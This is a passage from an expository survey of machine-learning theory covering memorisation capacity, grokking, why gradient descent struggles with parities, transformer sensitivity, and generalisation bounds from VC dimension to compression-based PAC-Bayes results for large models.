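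For several primes, including 113, the smallest networks that solved both old and new problems had slightly fewer parameters than this estimate, which suggests that they had found something more compact than a table of answers. Networks with plenty of spare capacity often generalised without delay too. The researchers therefore compared two times: how long a network took to memorise random data of the same size, and how long it took to generalise on the division problems. The time to memorise fell steeply as networks grew. It was roughly

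12 × e^(11.1f) passes through the data

where f is the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill. Data that fill half of the capacity take about 3,100 passes, while data that fill a tenth take about 37.

Small networks generalised before they could memorise. In larger ones, memorising was faster, and grokking began near the size where the two times were equal. Across ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, though grokking typically began at a size about 32% below the prediction. The researchers also predicted that above p ≈ 168 no network of any size would grok consistently. They found a few exceptions at primes up to 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. Capacity affected how quickly the networks could memorise, but networks with room to memorise did not always do so first.

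### Estimating a model's size from obscure facts

Companies often keep their models' parameter counts secret, so *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates them from what the models can recall. The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, such as the founding year of a little-known institution or the research field of a rarely cited computer scientist. A model can't work out these answers by reasoning, so it has to store them. Among 93 models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rose linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, and the fit explained 91% of the variation.

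The estimate for a single model is rough, with a 90% range extending about a factor of three in each direction. A model that refuses to answer questions it could answer will also seem smaller than it is. Newer models did not score noticeably better than older ones of the same size, even though small models have improved rapidly on tests of reasoning.

These estimates depend little on the pigeonhole principle. Storing a founding year takes about 9 bits, so the answers to 1,400 such questions would take about 12,600 bits, which would fit in 6,300 parameters at 2 bits each. The method works because models trained on similar text tend to learn common facts before rare ones, so success on rare facts indicates that a model has stored many others. If a developer trained a small model on the test questions, the method could greatly overestimate its size.

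### Copying and searching

The pigeonhole limit is strictest for the copying task that Jelassi and colleagues studied. The 32,000-bit memory in the earlier example can hold at most 2,050 random words. With one more word, the chance of a perfect copy is at most about 1 in 40,000. In practice, networks may need much more memory than this limit requires. Collins and colleagues found that their recurrent networks could reproduce a list of 64 random numbers only if each layer had at least 64 units, one per number.

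Cover's count gives a similar limit for search systems that represent every document and every query as a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. These systems often score a document by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in the query and adding the products. Each query then ranks the documents along one direction, and a set of documents can rank above the rest only if a flat boundary separates the two groups.

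Five documents with two numbers each are five points in a plane. A straight line can separate at most D(5, 3) = 22 sets of these points from the rest, where the 3 counts the two coordinates plus one degree of freedom for the line's position. If each of the ten pairs were the top two for some query, each of the ten sets of three would also be the top three for some query, because reversing the signs in a query reverses the ranking. Together with the empty set and the full set, that makes 22. But some document must rank first for some query, and that single document would be a 23rd set. So at least one pair can never be the top two, wherever training puts the points.

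Real systems use longer vectors. With 100 numbers per document and 1,000 documents, at most about 2^465 of the 2^1000 possible sets of documents can be ranked above all the others. That limit is still larger than the number of small sets, so we can't conclude from the count alone that such a system will fail on ordinary searches that need only a few documents.

### Why storage is not skill

Cover also examined how a unit that has learned random labels classifies a new pattern. A unit with many weights is full when it has learned two patterns per weight, but nearly every new pattern is still ambiguous, because some settings of the weights that fit all the old labels give it +1 and others give it −1.

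A model may have trouble using facts it has stored. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave each imaginary person only one biography with fixed wording, their models stored nearly as many bits per parameter as with varied wording. But the two researchers report from earlier work that models trained on such text can memorise it word for word and still be almost completely unable to answer questions about it. With varied wording, models could use the same facts to answer questions and make comparisons.

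A skill can also take far fewer bits to store than the answers it produces. A table of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries and takes about 11 million bits, while the rule for adding digits and carrying fits in a few lines and works for longer numbers too. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter on three-digit addition in two ways, either to reproduce given answers or with a form of reinforcement learning that rewarded its own correct attempts. At the same accuracy, the version trained on given answers had stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples.

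## Learnability: what training can find in feasible time

A class of functions is efficiently learnable if some method can closely approximate any function in it within a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n. Otherwise, the number of steps often grows exponentially. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10^30, far more steps than any computer could take.

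Having enough examples doesn't guarantee efficient learning, because the learner also needs an efficient method for finding the rule that fits them. For example, suppose the rule is the parity of an unknown subset of 30 input bits. With 40 random examples, the chance that only one parity fits them all is at least 99.9%, and Gaussian elimination can then find it in a few tens of thousands of elementary operations.

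In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks on randomly chosen parities. The networks had ten times as many hidden units as input bits, far more than a parity requires. Accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as the number of input bits rose, and at about 30 bits the networks did no better than chance.

### Why the gradient hardly depends on the parity

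Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. If we write their outputs as +1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1, the product of the two outputs averages to zero over all inputs, which means the parities are orthogonal. There are 2ⁿ parities on n input bits, all orthogonal to one another.

Now let h(x) be the target parity, p(x) the network's output at its current weights, and gⱼ(x) the slope of that output with respect to parameter j. If the loss is ½(p − h)², averaged over all inputs, its slope with respect to parameter j is

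E[p(x)gⱼ(x)] − E[h(x)gⱼ(x)]

where E stands for the average over inputs. The first term is the same for every target. Only the second depends on h, and it measures how strongly gⱼ correlates with the target.

Bessel's inequality limits how strongly one function can correlate with many orthogonal functions at once. The squares of gⱼ's correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to at most the average of gⱼ². Dividing by 2ⁿ and adding up over all parameters gives

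average squared size of the target-dependent part ≤ G²/2ⁿ

where the average is over all parities, and G² is the average over inputs of the sum of all the gⱼ².

For n = 30, 2ⁿ is about 1.07 billion, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically at most G/32,768. With batches of 100 examples, the random error in the estimated gradient is about G/10, more than 3,000 times as large. Reducing the error to the size of the target-dependent part would take about a billion examples per step, which is roughly the number of different inputs.

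A larger network doesn't help, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved the inequality for any architecture, and extra parameters that increase G also increase the random error. The gradient can still be informative at some weight settings, such as those near one that computes the right parity. But at any one setting, the target-dependent part of the gradient can reach a tenth of G for at most 100 of the billion parities, so a starting point that helps with those 100 is of little use for the rest.

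### Statistical queries and cryptography

This argument is closely related to an older theory of statistical-query learners. Such a learner asks for the average value of some quantity over all examples and receives an answer that is correct to within a small tolerance, but it never sees individual examples. The gradient of the average loss is one such average. As Shoshani and Shamir explain, Michael Kearns proved in 1998 that every such learner needs exponentially many queries to learn at least one parity. The proof doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture. Gaussian elimination avoids the limit because it uses the exact labels of individual examples.

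Stochastic gradient descent also uses individual examples, although it mixes them in batches. Abbe and Sandon, in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), showed that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities in polynomial time with small enough batches and carefully chosen starting weights, which need not depend on the parity. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021), worked out how this ability depends on numerical precision. Suppose all slopes lie between −1 and 1, and the computer rounds them to multiples of ρ. With batches of b examples and ρ below 1/(8b), stochastic gradient descent on a suitable network can imitate any method that learns from examples, including Gaussian elimination. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², it can do no more than a statistical-query learner.

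For batches of 256 examples, the first condition requires ρ to be below 1/2,048, well within the precision of 32-bit numbers. But the networks in these proofs are unusual because their designers choose the structure and starting weights so that the gradients record the examples and the network then runs an algorithm on them. The failure on parity therefore applies to ordinary networks with ordinary starting weights, and isn't a limit on everything gradient descent could do.

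Cryptography gives a stronger limit. A network of moderate size can represent any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. If gradient descent always found the weights with the lowest loss, it could learn all of these functions efficiently. Abbe and colleagues point out that this is impossible if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, and modern encryption relies on them. The limit applies to every efficient learner, so changing the training method would not help. The encryption function AES, discussed earlier, is a likely example of a function that no efficient learner can learn. Van Rooij and colleagues' claim that learning human-like behaviour is intractable is also meant to cover every learning method.

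Hardness results of this kind are about the worst case. They prove that a class contains some functions a learner cannot find, but a particular useful function may still be easy to find.

### When the parity is fixed in advance

The same caution applies to parity. The gradient argument averages over all parities, and Kearns's theorem guarantees only that each algorithm fails on some parity, so neither explains why a particular parity, such as the parity of all the input bits, is hard in practice. No theorem could show that a fixed function is hard for every algorithm, because a programmer could start the network with weights that compute it.

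Shoshani and Shamir studied a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and starting weights drawn from a normal distribution, trained by gradient descent with a little random noise added at each step. They proved that for any fixed parity over k bits, the number of steps needed for any meaningful progress grows exponentially with k.

The proof uses the fact that the gradient for a hidden unit's weights depends on how well the unit's on/off state correlates with the parity. For random weights, the average squared correlation is below 6e^(−k/4), which for k = 100 is less than one ten-billionth. The gradients are so small that the added noise determines how the weights move, making training a random walk. A unit that gives all the relevant bits equal weight can have a much larger correlation, but random starting weights almost never come close to that.

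The theorem's constants are loose. For a network with a few hundred units trained for 10,000 steps, the guarantee applies only to parities over roughly a thousand bits, whereas training already failed at about 30 bits in the experiments. The theorem also covers only one simple kind of network and a simplified loss.

### Flat regions without bad minima

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample to the idea that training will find whatever a large network can express if the network has few bad local minima. These are weight settings where the loss is still high but no small change lowers it, and people often imagine that training fails because it gets stuck in one.

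In a tree tensor network, each node of a tree combines the outputs of the nodes below it. The combination is linear in each input separately, but the inputs are multiplied together. These networks can compute every parity, so by Kearns's theorem gradient descent on the average loss cannot efficiently learn everything they express. Yet when such a network can compute the target exactly, every minimum-norm local minimum has zero loss. A weight setting is minimum-norm if no other setting that computes the same function has a smaller sum of squared weights. An idealised version of gradient descent that starts from a minimum-norm setting visits only minimum-norm settings.

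The difficulty can come from saddle points instead. At a saddle point, the slope is zero in every direction, but some path still leads downhill. For the parity of n bits, Furman and colleagues found a saddle point where moving a short distance r can lower the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). With 32 bits, that is r^17, so the downhill path is almost flat at first, and a step of length 0.1 lowers the loss by at most 10^−17 times the constant.

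Furman and colleagues don't prove that training spends exponentially long near this point. Their result also depends on the tree structure and the squared loss, and ordinary networks can have bad local minima. But the result shows that, under these conditions, a network with no bad local minima can still be unable to learn some of the functions it can express.

### Why sensitive functions are hard for transformers

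Transformers have trouble learning the parity of a whole string, although recurrent networks learn it easily and still compute it correctly on longer strings. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace this to parity's high average sensitivity, which is the number of bits whose flipping would change the output, averaged over all inputs. Parity has the highest possible value, n, because flipping any of the n bits changes the output. The average sensitivity of majority, which asks whether more than half of the bits are ones, grows only in proportion to √n, and that of a function that returns the first bit is 1.

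Attention averages information over many tokens, so flipping one of n bits usually changes the result by only about 1/n. To compute parity, the network has to magnify that small change until it reverses the answer. It can do so with layer normalisation, which divides a token's numbers by their standard deviation. If the numbers are almost equal, their standard deviation is tiny, so dividing by it greatly magnifies their differences. But this works only while the numbers stay almost equal, and a slight change to the weights can make them differ too much.

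Hahn and Rofin proved that this makes solutions for sensitive functions fragile. Suppose a transformer computes parity with outputs of +1 and −1, and its layers are wide enough relative to its depth. On long enough inputs, even a tiny random change to its weights alters the outputs by a mean square of almost 1, about as much as replacing them all with 0 would. The low-loss region around such a solution is therefore extremely narrow. In their experiments, the minima that training found for parity became sharper as the inputs got longer, while those for majority hardly changed.

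The narrowness suggests that random weights will rarely compute a sensitive function. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. With probability 1, a transformer with random weights has many strings with sensitivity zero, where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged, at every sufficiently long input length. Parity has no such strings, so the weight settings that compute it at all lengths, with a fixed margin of confidence, have zero volume.

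A Boolean function drawn uniformly at random has about a 63% chance of having at least one string with sensitivity zero, while for a random transformer the probability approaches 100%. The number of functions of each kind therefore does not fully explain why random transformers so often have such strings.

The theorem's implications for training are less clear. The theorem also covers the function that returns the first bit, because flipping that bit always changes the output, yet transformers learn this function reliably at moderate lengths. For a transformer with 4 layers of width 256, the guaranteed number of such strings exceeds the total number of strings until inputs are about 207 bits long, so the guarantee cannot hold for shorter inputs. Training also moves the weights away from their starting values. However, Kövér and colleagues found in experiments that low sensitivity persisted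 after training, and that transformers trained on parity never reached the right sensitivities.

### Testing the theories on trained transformers

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories with what transformers learned on 19 tasks, including parity, majority, binary addition, bracket matching and finding paths in graphs. Six of the theories concern expressivity, and only the sensitivity theory concerns learnability.

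In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers from scratch and tested them on inputs of the same length as those in training. In another, the length test, they trained on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested on sizes up to 256. They also gave the tasks to five pretrained language models, which had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. A task counted as easy if at least one model scored above 90% at the largest size, on a scale where chance is usually 0%. In the length test, the same model also had to pass at every smaller size.

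The table gives the number of correct predictions. Its last row gives the score for predicting that every task is hard.

| Theory | Main assumption about transformers | Same length (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) | Language models (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Attention selects one earlier position | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC⁰ | Attention selects one position anywhere | 12 | 8 | 8 |
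| TC⁰ | Constant-depth circuits with majority gates | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | Attention only counts earlier positions | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | Positions exchange limited messages but compute without limit | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | Little information passes from earlier to later text | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | Highly sensitive functions are hard to learn | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| None | Every task is hard | 11 | 10 | 15 |

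C-RASP did best among the theories that cover all the tasks, although it wrongly predicted that transformers would fail at some simple lookups. TC⁰, the circuit class that limits a single pass, predicted training results poorly. It predicted that 17 tasks would be easy, but only 8 of them were easy in the same-length experiment. Both of its predictions of failure were correct. On the language models, every theory that covers all the tasks did worse than predicting failure every time.

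Predictions of success are less reliable because they often rest on hand-designed weights, or only on the lack of a proof that the task is impossible. A correct prediction of failure can also have the wrong explanation. Several expressivity theories predicted that transformers would fail at parity, but the trained networks could not even fit their training examples. With 65,536 training examples of 8-bit inputs, training accuracy was between 50% and 59%, although there are only 256 different 8-bit strings. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is learning, and that sensitivity is probably the closest to the right explanation.

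### Making a hard target learnable without more capacity

A network that can already express the target may not need extra capacity, which can even coincide with worse results. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained transformers on parities over half of the input bits. Doubling both the width factor and the number of training steps while using 30 times as many examples lowered the final accuracy. The larger run used each example about 21 times instead of 320, and optimisation slowed so much that accuracy on the training data stayed low too. Giving the larger datasets proportionally more steps reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

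Changing the target can matter much more. If the parity involves only 3 of 30 bits, there are 4,060 candidates instead of a billion, and the gradient bound rises from G/32,768 to about G/64. Paren describes earlier work by Boaz Barak and colleagues, who found that standard networks learn such sparse parities. The number of steps needed grows roughly as a power of n, and the exponent depends on the number of relevant bits. The loss hardly changes for a long period while the weights on the relevant bits slowly grow, and then accuracy improves suddenly.

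The choice of inputs also affects whether training can learn a parity. Two parities that differ in one bit give different answers only when that bit is 1. If each bit is 1 only a quarter of the time, these parities agree on three quarters of the inputs, so they are no longer orthogonal and the gradient can distinguish between groups of them. Amit Daniely and Eran Malach proved in 2020 that gradient descent can learn parities from certain uneven inputs like these.

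Some targets also contain their own intermediate stages. With bits written as +1 and −1, a network learning the function x₁x₂x₃ does not improve its fit by finding x₁ alone. With x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, finding x₁ improves the fit and makes the x₁x₂ term easier to detect, which in turn makes the x₁x₂x₃ term easier to detect. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues call this structure a staircase, and showed that a property of this type is close to both necessary and sufficient for stochastic gradient descent to learn sparse functions on networks with one hidden layer.

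When the target has no such stages, a teacher can supply them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network to give the parity of the slopes in a set of images, each containing a line that sloped up or down. Trained only on the final answer, the network learned slowly, and with enough images it made no progress in 20,000 steps. With an additional label for each line's slope, the same network did much better in 2,500 steps. Altabaa and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained transformers to determine whether a graph contains a particular connection. The transformers failed when trained only on the final answer but learned the task when they received feedback on every connection.

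Writing out intermediate results in a scratchpad, such as the running parity of a string, helps for the same reason, since each step then depends on only two bits. Hahn and Rofin note that the sharp minima disappear when a transformer can do this. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) derived an upper limit on the error of an idealised learner biased toward small weights and flat minima. For parity, the limit grows linearly with the input length if the learner writes out the steps, and exponentially if it doesn't. But an upper limit can be far above the actual error, so its exponential growth doesn't prove that learning without the steps must fail.

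If a learner has to discover the steps by trial and error and gets each of n steps right with probability p, it completes the whole sequence with probability only pⁿ. If a teacher shows it all but the last step, its chance of success rises to p. Once it has learned the last step, the teacher can also hide the one before, and so on back to the start.

Amani, Lotfi and colleagues tested this in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) with a chain of 16 linked parities, where a random answer has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being valid. They trained a one-billion-parameter language model to imitate 1,024 worked examples, then rewarded it for generating correct answers, but it learned only the format. The same model learned the task in fewer than 700 training iterations with a curriculum that revealed part of each solution and gradually hid more of it. The method requires worked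 solutions, and it gave no benefit to models whose earlier training already covered most of the problem types.

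## Sample efficiency: how many examples learning needs

In the parity example from the previous section, about 40 random examples were enough to single out one of a billion candidates. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Statistical learning theory gives a similar guarantee for any finite hypothesis class, including the functions a neural network can compute. The guarantee assumes that the training examples are independent and come from the same source as the test examples.

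### A million weights and 555 million examples

A function's training error is the share of the training examples it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it gets a new example wrong. For a single function chosen before anyone looks at the data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the training error is misleadingly low:

P(true error − training error ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

where n is the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, the training error has at most a 0.7% chance of being too low by 5 percentage points or more.

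Training breaks the condition, because it picks the function for its low training error. One person who tosses a coin ten times has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten heads. If 1,000 people do it, the chance that at least one of them gets ten heads is about 62%. The union bound allows for this: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. So if H is the hypothesis class and |H| the number of functions in it, the chance that any of them has a training error too low by t is at most |H|e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a chosen failure probability δ and solving for t gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H satisfies

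true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The bound covers all the functions at once, so it holds for whichever one the training method returns.

A network with one million 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000 weight settings, so it can compute at most that many functions, and ln|H| is at most about 11.1 million. For a gap of 0.1 at 95% confidence, n must be about 555 million. Using 32-bit weights would double that. A single function fixed in advance needs only 150 examples for the same guarantee, so developers can check a finished network with few examples, provided they held them back from training.

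With any source of examples and any training method, 555 million examples are enough, but a particular learner may need far fewer. This bound is also inflated because it counts weight settings, many of which compute the same function. For the 2,001-parameter network from the first section, counting bit patterns gives 2.2 million examples, while counting the 2^128 possible functions gives about 4,600.

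### VC dimension

If weights can take any real value, |H| is infinite and the finite-class bound is useless. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, instead measures a class by the labellings it can produce. A class shatters a set of points if it can label them yes or no in every possible way, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it can shatter.

Straight lines in the plane can label three points in all 8 ways, provided the points don't lie on one line. For four points, Cover's formula gives at most 14 of the 16 labellings, so the VC dimension is 3. Beyond three points, the number of labellings that lines can produce grows much more slowly than the total number of possible labellings. There are infinitely many lines, but they can label 1,000 points in at most 999,002 of the 2^1000 possible ways.

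With high probability, the gap between training and true error for a class with VC dimension d is at most proportional to √(d ln n / n), where n is the number of training examples. A class has such a guarantee for every source of examples exactly when its VC dimension is finite (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*).

Peter Bartlett and colleagues proved in 2017 that the VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights and L layers is at most proportional to WL log W, and that some networks come close to this bound. A deeper network can therefore have a higher VC dimension than a shallower one with the same number of weights. When a network has more weights than training examples, the resulting guarantee about its error on new data is usually vacuous, meaning no better than random guessing would achieve.

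The number of parameters alone does not determine the VC dimension. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves sin(αx), which have one parameter, α, and an infinite VC dimension. With enough digits, α can give the curve any pattern of signs at any number of suitably placed points. But a class of |H| functions has a VC dimension of at most log₂|H|. If α has only 32 bits, there are at most 2³² curves, so the VC dimension is at most 32.

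### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on correct labels, then trained the same designs on random ones. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in 10 classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. These are the results for two networks trained without any of the usual measures against overfitting:

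| Dataset | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Correct | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet | Correct | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Networks trained on random labels were about as accurate as guessing on test data. They still fitted the training labels with the same training settings, and training took at most a few times longer. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the CIFAR-10 networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks were learning the remaining pattern while memorising the random labels.

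The two CIFAR-10 runs had the same network, images and training method. Any bound on the gap that depends only on these must have the same value in both, and that value has to be at least 90 points to cover the run with random labels. It therefore can't explain why the gap was only 14 points with correct labels. This rules out three explanations that researchers had hoped would account for generalisation:

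- a low VC dimension
- a low Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels
- uniform stability, which limits how much the trained network can change when one example is replaced, whatever the labels

The random-label result also undermines a common defence of the classical account, which is that the network can express many functions but gradient descent reaches only a small, simple subset. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if this subset were small enough for the classical bounds to be informative, training would have failed on the random labels.

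Zhang and colleagues also tested whether regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage complicated fits, was the main cause of generalisation. On CIFAR-10, turning off weight decay and random cropping lowered test accuracy only from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet, turning off all the regularisers lowered it much more, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but guessing would be expected to score only 0.1%.

The experiment doesn't contradict the theorems, which give guarantees for small classes but don't imply that learners with large classes must fail. The network could also be expected to memorize the random CIFAR-10 labels, because they contain about 166,000 bits, only about a tenth of a bit for each of the network's 1.65 million parameters. The experiment doesn't rule out explanations that depend on the labels or on the particular function that training found.

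### Giving some functions more weight than others

The finite-class bound divides the failure probability equally, so each function gets δ/|H|. An unequal division works just as well. Let P be a prior, a probability distribution over functions that someone fixes before seeing the data, and give function h a failure probability of P(h)δ. These shares still add up to at most δ. Solving e^(−2nt²) = P(h)δ for t gives

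true error of h ≤ training error of h + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Wilson calls this the countable hypothesis bound. If P is uniform, then P(h) = 1/|H| and the formula becomes the finite-class bound. Counting functions is therefore the special case in which no function gets preference over any other.

The bound holds for any prior chosen independently of the training data, even one that is wrong or doesn't match how the network was trained. A badly chosen prior only makes the bound looser. If the prior could depend on the training data, one could assign all the probability to the function that training had just found, and the term ln(1/P(h)) would vanish.

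File size gives a convenient prior. Choose a format for compressed networks in advance, and give a function whose file has k bits a prior probability of 2^(−k). If a trained network compresses to 1 kB, or 8,192 bits, then ln(1/P(h)) is about 5,700, and a gap of 0.1 at 95% confidence needs about 284,000 examples. It makes no difference whether the uncompressed network has a million weights or a billion. (If files can have different lengths, the prior also has to account for the length, which adds about 900 examples.)

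This bound can be tighter for correct labels than for random ones. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels in 10 classes will almost never compress below 166,000 bits, because no format chosen in advance can shorten most random data. At that size, the bound allows a gap of more than 100%, so it gives no guarantee. Correct labels follow patterns, so a network that fits them may compress to a much smaller file.

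### A polynomial of order 150

Wilson's polynomial, described in the first section, shows how a soft inductive bias works in this bound. The polynomial has terms up to x^150, and training minimises its error on the data plus a penalty of

2⁰w₀² + 2¹w₁² + 2²w₂² + … + 2^150 w₁₅₀²

where w_j is the coefficient of x^j. It fits smooth curves reasonably well from noisy-looking samples, and it can also fit pure noise perfectly. It therefore shows the same combination of behaviours as the image networks, with nothing but a penalised sum of powers.

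Suppose the coefficients are multiples of 0.01 and the polynomial's sign answers a yes-or-no question. We can turn the penalty into a prior by making P proportional to e^(−penalty). The line 1 + x has a penalty of 3, and under this prior it needs about 2,400 examples for a gap of 0.1 at 95% confidence. Under a uniform prior over coefficients between −2 and 2, it needs about 45,000.

Adding terms up to x^1500 gives the class ten times as many coefficients, so the uniform prior needs about 450,000 examples. With the penalty, the line still needs only about 2,400, because the prior already gives high probability to zero coefficients on high powers. The class still includes x^20, but its penalty is about a million, so the same guarantee would need about 52 million examples.

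Wilson also compared three polynomials on training sets of 10 to 100 examples: one of order 2, one of order 15, and one of order 15 with a penalty that rises with the power of each term. The data came from a quadratic, a polynomial of order 15 and a cosine. The penalised polynomial did as well as or better than the others on all three functions at every training set size. It needed no more data than a simpler model when a simple curve was enough, and it could still use the higher powers when they were needed to fit the data.

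### PAC-Bayes bounds and the search for a better measure

The countable hypothesis bound requires a description of one exact function. PAC-Bayes bounds instead apply to the average error of a distribution Q over functions or weight settings. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with a small extra term plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q, which measures how much more specific Q is than the prior P.

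For example, suppose Q draws only weight settings that fit the training data, with the same relative probabilities as P. If P gives these settings a total probability of v, the divergence is ln(1/v). The bound therefore depends on v and not on the total number of settings. Even if v is 1 in 2^100, about 4,100 examples are enough for a gap of at most 0.1 at 95% confidence.

Researchers have proposed many other complexity measures for trained networks, including the size of the weights and the sharpness of the minimum, meaning how quickly the loss rises when the weights change. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues compared more than 40 of these measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They varied seven aspects of the networks and their training, such as width, depth and batch size, and checked whether each measure ranked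 the networks in the same order as the gap between their training and test error.

In a simple correlation, a measure that only detects depth will seem to predict generalisation if deeper networks happen to have larger generalisation gaps. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differed in only one aspect at a time. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a hypothetical measure that captured depth perfectly and was otherwise random scored 0.362 on the simple correlation but only 0.11 on the controlled one.

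Measures based on sharpness, including some from PAC-Bayes bounds, did best overall. Many measures based on the size of the weights did badly, and some ranked networks in the wrong order, giving lower "complexity" to networks with larger gaps. Zhang and colleagues had seen a similar failure in a linear model of handwritten digits. Processing the images first with a wavelet transform halved the test error but increased the size of the weights from about 220 to 390.

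Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that no formula can always estimate a network's true error accurately from only the training data and the trained network. Suppose a network can give some set of inputs every possible labelling, and the training examples cover at most half of that set. The remaining inputs could have any labels, so the same training data and trained network are compatible with both a low and a high true error. The paper proves that any such formula is off by about 12.5 percentage points or more for a large share of the combinations of learning algorithm and data source.

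Knowing the training algorithm helps, but there is a trade-off between how well an algorithm learns and how accurately its error can be estimated. If an algorithm learns a suitable set of parities well, no estimate of its error can be accurate to within 25 percentage points for every data source. Gastpar and colleagues conclude that a bound can be tight only under assumptions about the algorithm or the data, though they acknowledge disagreement about which published bounds their first theorem covers.

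Despite these theorems, anyone can still measure the error on held-out examples. But the researcher Gintare Karolina Dziugaite told Communications of the ACM that such a measurement is precise but "essentially silent" as an explanation.

### Bounds that work for large networks

When Jiang and colleagues wrote in 2019, almost all bounds for practical networks were vacuous. Compression has since produced some that are not. Wilson describes a 2022 proof by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues that, with 95% confidence, a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. Even with no training errors, the network would have to compress to about 500 bytes for the simple formula above to give that bound.

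In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for language models, including models with billions of parameters. They had to adapt the method because a language model's loss on a single token has no upper limit and the tokens in a text are not independent. In 2025, Marc Finzi and colleagues obtained bounds that also get tighter as models grow. Some of these bounds do so because larger trained models can compress better, whereas a bound based on the number of weight settings always gets worse with size.

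These bounds don't explain why the networks compress so well. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this leaves a gap in explanations of generalisation that appeal to simplicity. A compression bound is tight only if some function that fits the data has a short description under the chosen prior. Lotfi and colleagues attribute the short description to the structure of real datasets, but that is an assumption about the data and doesn't follow from the theorem. Even for data with a short description, the bound doesn't explain why gradient descent finds a compressible network.

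A second objection is that a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. Wilson answers that switching programming languages lengthens the description by at most the length of a translation program, typically some kilobytes, which is negligible beside terabytes of data. This answer works well for large models but is less convincing for the tightest bounds. Adding 1 kB to a network that compresses to 1 kB doubles the number of examples needed, so a bound that is valid in both languages may be informative in only one.

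### Learning to reason with 26 bytes

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, by Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), is a recent example of a small update. They froze all 7.6 billion parameters of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes the model's weight matrices only along a few of their most important directions. Fixed random matrices determine how each trainable number shifts those directions, and the whole network can share the same numbers. Thirteen trainable parameters of 16 bits each take up 26 bytes.

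The researchers trained these parameters on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level maths problems, with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The model reached about 91% on the test problems. The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper gives two baselines. Its text puts the original model at 76%, a gain of 15 points. Its results table has 88.2% before training and 91.8% after, a gain of only 3.6 points. The table takes its baseline from an earlier study and lists 76.0% as the score of a smaller model with 3 billion parameters.

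The same table shows a clearer gain on harder problems. Training 13 parameters raised the average across six maths benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2%.

Supervised training, in which the model learned to imitate written solutions, did much worse with so few parameters. It reached 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, while reinforcement learning reached 91% and 95%. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training makes the model learn many details of the written solutions that don't matter, such as their wording. In reinforcement learning, the only useful information is whether each attempt was right. With four attempts per problem, the model gets at most four bits per problem in each pass through the data.

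### What the frozen model contributed

Thirteen parameters are too few to hold a method for solving maths problems from scratch. They select one of at most 2^208 variants of a roughly 15-gigabyte model. Morris and colleagues propose that the frozen model already had the necessary knowledge and that the update mainly changed its style, for example by making it write longer solutions.

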